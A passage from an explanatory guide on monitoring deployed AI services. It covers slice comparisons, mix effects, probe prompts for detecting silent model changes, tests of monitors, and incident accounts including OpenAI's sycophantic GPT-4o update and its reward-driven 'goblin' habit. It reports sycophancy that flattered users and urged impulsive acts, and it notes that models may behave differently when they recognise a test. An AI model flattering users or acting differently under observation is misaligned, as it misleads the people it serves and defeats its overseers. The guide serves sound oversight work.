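A slice can have a high risk ratio without having changed. In the invented service, the unwanted behaviour is always 11 times as common among students as among everyone else, so a search for high ratios would find students after every alarm.

Suppose a fault in the service's voice mode, which handles 5% of conversations, adds 1,000 cases a day. Students use voice mode as often as other people do.

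| Slice | Cases before | Cases after | Risk ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice mode | 50 | 1,050 | 21 |
| Students | 550 | 650 | 4.3 |
| All traffic | 1,000 | 2,000 | |

Both slices have high ratios and contain more than 20% of the cases. To separate them, the operator can compare the cases after the alarm with those before it, rather than with ordinary conversations. Of the 1,100 voice-mode cases on the two days, 95% came after the change, compared with 50% of the other cases, so the ratio is 1.9. For students the ratio is 0.72, because their cases grew more slowly than everyone else's.

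MacroBase's documentation describes a database command, DIFF, that could do this because it accepts any two tables with the same columns. By default, it drops slices with a ratio below 1.5 or a support below 20%, so it would keep voice mode and drop students. It can also search combinations of attributes, such as one app version in one country. In the documentation's sample result, all 38 unusual records come from Canada and 30 of them from version 1 of an app, so an operator who looked only at the version would miss the other eight. The ratio for Canada is infinite because there are no unusual records anywhere else.

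A large service may have too many attribute values to count exactly. MacroBase saves memory by tracking the most frequent values, but many of these are also common among ordinary records. *Sketching Linear Classifiers over Data Streams* (2017) instead trains a small classifier on the stream to tell unusual records from ordinary ones. The attributes with the largest weights tend to have extreme risk ratios, and this approach found high-risk attributes better than MacroBase's frequency-based method.

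Stored sketches can help too. *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries* searched for slices in which about 30% or more of the values were above the 99th percentile of all the data, at least 30 times the overall rate. The search returned 19 candidates. An operator with a quantile sketch for each slice could find slices with unusually many slow responses in the same way, without going back to the raw logs.

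None of these searches can find a fault that the labels miss. Abuzaid and colleagues acknowledge that MacroBase's default detector finds only values that are extreme in the data as a whole, and misses problems that appear only when the data is divided into groups.

### The mix effect

In the start-of-term example, a larger share of students doubled the overall rate although neither group's own rate changed. To see how to measure such an effect, suppose a service has two groups of users, and the share of the second group grows from 10% to 20%:

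| Group | Share before | Share after | Rate before and after | Part of total before | Part of total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.008% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.010% | 0.020% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 0.019% | 0.028% |

The overall rate rises by 47%, but the model behaves exactly as before with both groups. With 10 million conversations a day, cases would grow from 1,900 to 2,800 a day.

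To separate the two kinds of change, let $w_g$ be the share of traffic from group $g$ and $r_g$ its rate, and mark the values after the change with a prime. The change in the overall rate $R$ is then

$$R' - R = \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,\frac{r_g + r'_g}{2} + \sum_g \frac{w_g + w'_g}{2}\,(r'_g - r_g)$$

The first sum is the mix effect, and the second is the effect of changes in the rates. In the table, the first sum is $-0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.009$ percentage points, which is the whole increase, and the second is zero.

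If group B's rate had also risen, from 0.1% to 0.12%, the total would have reached 0.032%. The mix effect would then be $-0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.11 = 0.010$ points and the rate effect $0.15 \times 0.02 = 0.003$ points. About three quarters of the increase would come from the change in mix, and the rest from the model or something else that affected group B.

The operator can usually calculate the shares exactly from the logs, but has to estimate the rates from a sample. If a judge reads 100,000 conversations a day, it finds about 10 cases in group B on a day before the change and 20 on a day after, when the sample contains twice as many group B conversations. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.47 to 2.1, so the operator can't rule out a doubling by comparing single days. Using ten days before the change and ten after would narrow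 the interval to between 0.79 and 1.27.

It is therefore often quicker to calculate how many cases the new mix alone would produce. With the old rates and the new shares, the operator should expect 28 cases a day in the sample instead of 19. If the count stays close to 28, the change in mix explains the alarm.

The result depends on the choice of groups. If group B contains both children and adults, and the share of children grows, the formula will count the effect as a change in group B's rate. Finer groups reduce this problem, but each contains fewer cases.

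A change in the model can also change the mix. If an update makes the assistant worse at programming, programmers may leave, and every other group's share of the traffic will grow. The formula would correctly show a mix effect, but the update would have caused it.

### Probe prompts

A probe is a prompt that the operator sends to the model repeatedly. Because the input stays the same, a lasting change in the answers has to come from the model, its settings or the servers, not from a change in who is using the service.

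To investigate an alarm, the operator can take probes from real conversations in which the unwanted behaviour occurred. Random prompts would be of little use, because the behaviour would appear in only 1 of 10,000 answers. Suppose instead that the old version shows the behaviour in 20% of its answers to the selected prompts, and the new version in 40%. Then 200 answers from each version would contain about 40 and 80 cases, a difference of more than four standard errors.

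Both versions have to generate new answers to the prompts. The operator chose these prompts because their stored answers showed the behaviour, so even an unchanged model would show it less often on a second attempt.

Customers who rent a model usually can't run the old version beside the new one, but they can send the same probe every hour and watch for changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, December 2025) shows that the probe can be very short. The prompt is the single letter "x", and the reply is one token.

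Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, along with the answer. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in groups and the other requests affect the arithmetic. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average them over several requests. If $\bar{a}_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$ in one period, $\bar{a}'_i$ the average in the next, and $K$ the number of tokens, the distance between the periods is

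$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |\bar{a}_i - \bar{a}'_i|$$

To measure the method's accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them further, removing some of their weights or adding noise to the weights. The table compares the method with two alternatives. ROC-AUC measures how well each one tells altered models from unaltered ones, and the costs are for hourly requests at GPT-4.1 prices.

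| Method | Probe | ROC-AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x", one token in reply | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, 50 tokens in reply to each | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the two most accurate methods overlap, so the lead over the benchmark could be due to chance. The difference in cost, a factor of more than 2,000, is too large to be explained that way.

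In their live test of the 189 rented services, Chauvin and colleagues didn't know when a model had changed, so they couldn't tune the alarm on known cases. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 answers with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its average over the latest 100 comparisons, and also above 1.0. The first condition prevents alarms from services whose numbers always vary a lot, and the second filters out small shifts. An $S$ of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

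Twelve standard deviations is a very cautious limit, but the test involved about 375,000 hourly comparisons. If the values had been independent and normally distributed, a limit of three standard deviations would have produced about 500 false alarms. Like any rule with a moving baseline, this one can also miss gradual changes. A shift of 1.0 that takes 30 days to develop adds only about 0.03 to each comparison, so it would never set off the alarm.

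*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. No provider confirmed any of them. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers about the earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. The share of false alarms among the 37 is therefore unknown, as is the number of changes the rule missed.

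### Probes without log-probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In February 2026, several of these researchers introduced B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the answer.

B3IT relies on prompts, called border inputs, for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. It sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses among tokens, to zero, so the model should always choose the most likely one. With most prompts, the answer begins with the same token every time, and a small change in the model makes no difference. With a border input, rounding and small variations between requests decide the tie, so the first token varies. Even a tiny change in the model is likely to break the tie, and one of the two tokens then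 stops appearing.

A simple program can find border inputs by sending many short random prompts three times each and keeping those that don't get the same answer every time. With up to 1,000 prompts, it found at least one border input on 73% of 131 services. The program then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, and later checks collect three answers to each.

Five prompts are much better than one because each prompt gets only three answers. If two first tokens are equally likely, all three answers begin with the same token a quarter of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is only about 0.1%.

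In tests on nine open-weight models, B3IT reached a ROC-AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative reached 0.88 for $67. The researchers also ran B3IT daily on 53 live services for 23 days. They counted a change when the distance from the baseline stayed below a limit for at least four days and then above it for at least four. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports eight changes. One is the swap that Together AI listed in its changelog. Two others involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other providers. Together AI redirected that model to a newer version during the same period, so those providers may have done the same.

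### What probes miss

Both methods examine only the beginning of an answer. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by adjusting when the model stops, without changing the first token. A probe that starts a new conversation would also have missed the Claude Code bug that affected sessions after an hour of inactivity.

Faults that affect few requests are also hard to catch. When Anthropic's routing bug sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, hourly probes would have had about an 18% chance of reaching one of those servers in a day. Even then, one unusual answer barely changes an average of 24. Because the routing tended to send the same user to the same kind of server, probes from a single account could have missed the fault even after it spread. Operators should spread probes over several accounts and regions.

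A dishonest provider could recognise the probes and treat them differently. Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk creating inconsistencies that customers could find elsewhere.

An operator can learn little from a changed probe result about why the change happened or whether it matters. Log-probability tracking can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and it can detect a single additional step of training, which users might never notice. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts text to tokens. An operator who finds that a probe and a behaviour changed on the same day still has to show that the two are connected.

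### Reading examples and testing a cause

Comparing slices makes reading cases more efficient. In the voice-mode example, the fault caused only half of all cases after the alarm, but about 95% of those in voice mode. Someone who reads 20 voice-mode cases will therefore find about 19 caused by the fault.

The reader also needs examples from before the alarm, or normal features of voice conversations may look like clues. Shuffling old and new cases and hiding their dates lets the reader describe differences without knowing which group is supposed to be worse. A language model can also propose differences. Either way, the operator should check each one on conversations that weren't used to find it.

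Suppose the reader notices that the new cases all contain a summary, and the update log shows that the operator recently told the model to summarise long voice answers. That instruction is a plausible cause, but the slice comparison can't confirm it, because voice mode may also have received a new speech-recognition program or a new group of users in the same week. Roy notes in *Toward Interpretable and Actionable Data Analysis with Explanations and Causality* that the dangers of treating correlations as causes are well documented.

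Deleting a slice from the data doesn't identify the cause either, because it shows only how many cases the slice contains. Without voice mode, the invented service's total would return almost to normal whether the summaries, the speech recognition or the users were responsible.

To test a suspected cause, the operator has to change it and leave everything else the same. The operator could remove the instruction from a randomly chosen half of voice conversations, so that new users and new speech recognition affect both halves equally. If the instruction is responsible, a sample of 10,000 conversations from each half would contain about 21 cases in the half with the instruction and 1 in the half without it. A difference that large would be clear within a day.

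For a fault that began in training, such a test is much harder, because the operator may have to train the model again.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI faced a fault of this kind in its goblin investigation, which it described in April 2026. When staff first counted the word "goblin" in November 2025, at the safety researcher's request, it was not common enough to seem alarming, despite the 175% rise.

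After the launch of GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase. This time, OpenAI compared slices and found that the increase was concentrated in the Nerdy setting. It reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT.

The ratio of 78 narrowed the search, but several causes could have produced it. For example, people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. The setting's instructions also included "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which OpenAI says explains part of the habit.

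OpenAI suspected that training was the cause because the word had become more common with each new model. During reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The interests of Nerdy users can't explain this result, because the answers being compared were for the same task. A reward unaffected by the words would favour them in about half the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it examined, so readers can't calculate how likely such a result would be by chance.

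The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also appeared without them. To find out whether it was spreading, OpenAI tracked the mention rates with and without the instructions during training. Both rose by nearly the same proportion.

A slice comparison can hide a problem's spread beyond one setting. If the rates inside and outside the setting both triple, the ratio between them stays the same, and the problem still appears confined to that setting.

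OpenAI thinks that later training reinforced the habit. Some highly rewarded answers mentioned creatures, the model then produced more answers like them, and some of those became training examples. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further checks also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

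OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026. Total mentions of goblins would have fallen by about 66% if the affected users' responses had then mentioned them at the ordinary rate. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it used words like "goblin" more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so staff added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit. An operator who thought the setting was the cause would have expected the habit to disappear with it.

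OpenAI doesn't report training two otherwise identical models with and without the reward, which would have been the most direct test. Its evidence is the reward's scores for the same tasks and the parallel rise during training, which together make the explanation convincing. The figures for GPT-5.5 can't show whether the repair worked, because that model started training before OpenAI made the repair.

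## Testing whether the monitor works

In the goblin case, people noticed the new habit before anyone had counted how often the word appeared. An operator can look for such gaps in monitoring earlier by testing the monitor on traffic that contains a known change.

### What a quiet week shows

A monitor raises no alert when nothing has changed, but also when a change is too small to detect, when it affects something nobody measures, or when part of the monitor has stopped running.

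Suppose the judge in the invented service reads 100,000 conversations a day, and the operator raises an alarm at 20 or more cases of the unwanted behaviour.

| What happened | Chance of a week with no alarm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| The behaviour became 30% more common | 74% |
| The behaviour doubled | 0.5% |
| The assistant began to quote last year's tax thresholds | 98% |

A week without alerts almost rules out a doubling of the behavior the judge checks for, but it is only weak evidence against a 30% rise. It is no evidence against outdated tax advice, because the judge doesn't check for that.

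### Replaying ordinary periods

To measure false alarms, the operator runs the monitor over stored traffic from a period when nothing went wrong and counts the alarms. The monitor should receive the data in time order and use only information that would have been available on each day. The charts of Helm and colleagues would fail this condition because their coordinates were computed partly from later rounds.

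A short replay supports only a weak claim about how rarely the monitor raises false alarms. If false alarms come at random with an average run length of $L$ days, the probability of none in $T$ days is $e^{-T/L}$, which is 5% when $L$ is about $T/3$. Ninety days without an alarm therefore support an average run length of at least 30 days, with 95% confidence. To support the 290 days calculated for the limit of 20, the operator would need about 870 days without an alarm, and few AI services stay the same for that long.

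The choice of test period can also mislead. Leaving out holidays, launches and major news removes the days most likely to cause false alarms. Doing this, or replaying the same months used to set the thresholds, makes the monitor look better than it is. A period that looks ordinary may also contain an undiscovered fault, in which case a correct alarm would be counted as false. This could have happened in a replay of Claude's traffic from mid-August 2025, which probably looked ordinary at the time, although the routing fault had already begun.

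### Planting changes

To measure the detection rate and delay, the operator changes a copy of the traffic in a known way and checks whether and when the alarm goes off. In the invented service, the operator could add 1,000 conversations showing the unwanted behaviour to each day's copied log, which would double the behaviour's rate without exposing any user to it.

The operator has to set a time limit for counting a change as caught, because any chart eventually raises an alarm. With a limit of one week, the chart above would catch nearly every planted doubling but only about 8 of 30 planted rises of 30%.

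If the true detection rate is $p$, the probability of catching all of $n$ independent planted changes is $p^n$. For $n = 30$, this falls to 5% at

$$p = 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.905$$

With 95% confidence, catching all 30 therefore supports a detection rate of at least about 90%. The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table.

| Planted | Caught | Supported detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | At least 74% |
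| 30 | 29 | At least 85% |
| 30 | 30 | At least 90% |
| 300 | 300 | At least 99% |

These figures hold only for changes of the kind and size that the operator planted. If the 30 planted changes are 10 rises in refusals, 10 shifts in topic and 10 slow servers, the operator can claim only 74% for each kind. The changes should also start on different days and in different slices, because 30 copies of one change in the same week are closer to a single test than to 30.

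The people who design a monitor usually have certain faults in mind, and if they also design the test, they will plant those faults. A team that built a monitor for refusals and errors is unlikely to plant a fault like an assistant always recommending the same Lisbon hotel. It helps to have the test designed by people who don't know what the monitor measures.

Artificial cases can also be too easy to detect. Suppose a language model writes the planted conversations as clear examples, and the judge recognises 95% of them but only 50% of the real ones that a new fault produces. Planting 10 conversations a day raises the daily count from 10 to 19.5, and the alarm comes after about two days. A real fault that produces 10 conversations a day raises the count only to 15, and the alarm takes about eight days. An operator who adds positive scores directly to the judge's output instead of planting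 conversations tests only the chart.

A complete test includes the staff, because people may receive an alarm and still not stop the problem, as happened with OpenAI's test agents. The operator can send the people on duty an alarm from a planted change, without warning them, and record what they do.

### Replaying past incidents

The operator can also run the monitor over logs from a known fault and check when it would have raised an alarm. Real faults are a harder test than most planted ones because their sizes are realistic and they occur amid other changes.

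Hindsight makes a monitor look better when it is tested on a past incident. A monitor that counts the word "goblin" would detect the goblin habit early, but its designers added that word because of the incident. To make the test fairer, the operator can remove every rule that the incident prompted and use the thresholds from before it began.

The collection of incidents is also incomplete, because it contains only faults that somebody noticed. LinkedIn's test of AlerTiger had this weakness. Most operators also have few incidents, and an operator whose monitor catches four out of five can conclude only that its detection rate is probably at least 34%.

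### Claude's quality faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's routing fault was one of three that overlapped.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing fault begins, affecting 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 |
| 25 August | A misconfiguration causes stray characters, such as Thai in answers to English questions |
| 26 August | New code for choosing tokens exposes a compiler bug |
| 29 August | A routine load-balancing change spreads the routing fault, and complaints jump |
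| 2 September | Anthropic undoes the misconfiguration |
| 4 September | Anthropic corrects the routing and undoes the new code for Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic undoes the new code for Opus 3 |
| 18 September | The routing correction reaches the last platform |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The company had benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks by engineers, and it normally released new versions to a small group first. It says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which did not detect the damage.

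The complaints were hard to interpret because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Anthropic had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular updates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately suspect the load-balancing change, because such changes are routine.

The number of requests needed to detect a fault depends heavily on how the operator divides the traffic. Suppose, hypothetically, that users complain about 2% of normal answers and 4% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises to 2.016%. Even if nothing else affected the rate, the operator would need about 7 million requests for that rise to reach three standard errors. If 16% were misrouted, about 17,000 requests would be enough. An operator who compared complaint rates by server type would need only about 440 misrouted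 requests in either case, or somewhat more if complaints were clustered.

The compiler bug would have been hard to catch even with repeated prompts, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. For speed, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and under certain conditions it returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

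It was also hard to tell when the incident was over. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes a 9 September notice that listed the routing fault as resolved, along with a second fault in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that the second fault had also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It also promised better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

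The character check would catch a repeat of one fault. Evaluations that can tell broken software from working software are more widely useful, and an operator can test them by deliberately breaking a copy of the software. These evaluations did not prevent the similar confusion over Claude Code in spring 2026.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they were sure the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

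A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains why the checks before launch did not stop the update. The standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and the launch process included no evaluation for it. OpenAI trusted the favourable evaluations and A/B test results and launched the update.

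A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same ratings. If people rate flattery highly, training on ratings produces more flattery, and users in the test then give higher ratings. More data would only make that misleading result more precise. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping some measures, such as expert labels, out of training.

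OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. A test that introduces one change at a time would miss this kind of fault.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good. The company also planned to let volunteers test models early in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

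The new evaluation covers a fault that OpenAI already knew about. Letting testers' impressions block a launch can also stop faults that nobody has yet learned to measure. This safeguard is incomplete, though, and the goblin habit still reached users later that year.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

Both accounts come from the companies themselves. Attendees at NIST's workshops said they lacked standards for judging monitoring, so a reviewer with access to an operator's records should ask for the underlying numbers.

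| Ask for | A useful answer includes |
|---|---|
| Coverage by type of change | The number planted and caught for each type and size, who designed them, and the types nobody has tested |
| False alarms per week | Counts from live operation as well as replays, with holidays and launches left in |
| Delay | The time from the start of the change to the alarm, and from the alarm to a decision, including the slowest cases |
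| Share of alarms investigated | The number that staff closed without reading any conversations |
| Incidents first reported by outsiders | When each one began and what the monitor showed at the time |

All the figures should come from the same settings. Otherwise, an operator could report the false alarms from a high threshold and the detection delays from a low one.

The share of alarms investigated can matter more than the detection rate. If a monitor catches 90% of faults but staff have time to investigate only a quarter of the alarms, and choose them at random, they will investigate about 23% of the faults.

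Reports from outsiders also help estimate how many faults everyone missed. Suppose the monitor found 12 faults in a year, outsiders reported 10, and six are on both lists. The monitor found six of the outsiders' 10, which suggests a detection rate of 60% and a total of $12/0.6 = 20$ faults. The two lists contain 16 different faults, so about four remain unknown. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, but obvious faults are likely to be on both and subtle ones on neither, so the true total is probably higher. A short list from outsiders may mean only that they have no easy way to report a problem.

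### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires monitoring after release only for high-risk systems. These include certain AI systems in regulated products and systems for sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk just because many people use it.

The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name. Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can check that the system still complies with the Act. The provider must also have a monitoring plan and, where relevant, analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Monitoring has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks,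 but Article 72 does not set a detection rate, delay or limit on false alarms, or require the provider to test whether the monitoring would detect a fault.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance from the European Commission, with a template for the monitoring plan |
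| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the uses that the Act lists |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The guidance replaces a detailed template that the Commission was supposed to adopt as binding law by February 2026. According to a Council of the EU document, removing the harmonised plan is meant to offer more flexibility.

The new dates apply to parts of Chapter III of the Act, but the monitoring duty is in Article 72, which belongs to Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for some AI in regulated products. But the postponed parts contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check. Until those apply, it is unclear what a provider would have to measure.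 Systems on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A system that gave worse programming answers for a month would not normally meet this definition.

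If one company built both the model and the system, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office. The Office can order the company to give it access to the system, explain how it works and keep relevant data. It could use those powers to request most of the items in the reviewer's table.

### Open problems in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities for AI safety and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) name several unsolved problems in monitoring users and usage:

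- identifying risky or unhealthy behaviour efficiently, with few false positives;
- catching people who use several accounts or disguise their requests, without obstructing researchers who probe a system for weaknesses;
- protecting privacy while tracking usage;
- building infrastructure for sharing what operators learn;
- getting from usage data to a meaningful understanding of AI's effects.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that a monitor may become less reliable if developers train AI systems on its output, much as user ratings became a poor check on GPT-4o after OpenAI trained on them. Models can often tell when they are being tested, so an agent that recognises a planted scenario may behave differently than it would in live use. As companies use AI for more of their oversight of AI, they also find it harder to know whether that oversight works. Operators can partly check a judge model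 by testing it on planted cases that people wrote and labelled.

The document sets priorities but does not test methods. Its contributors also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.
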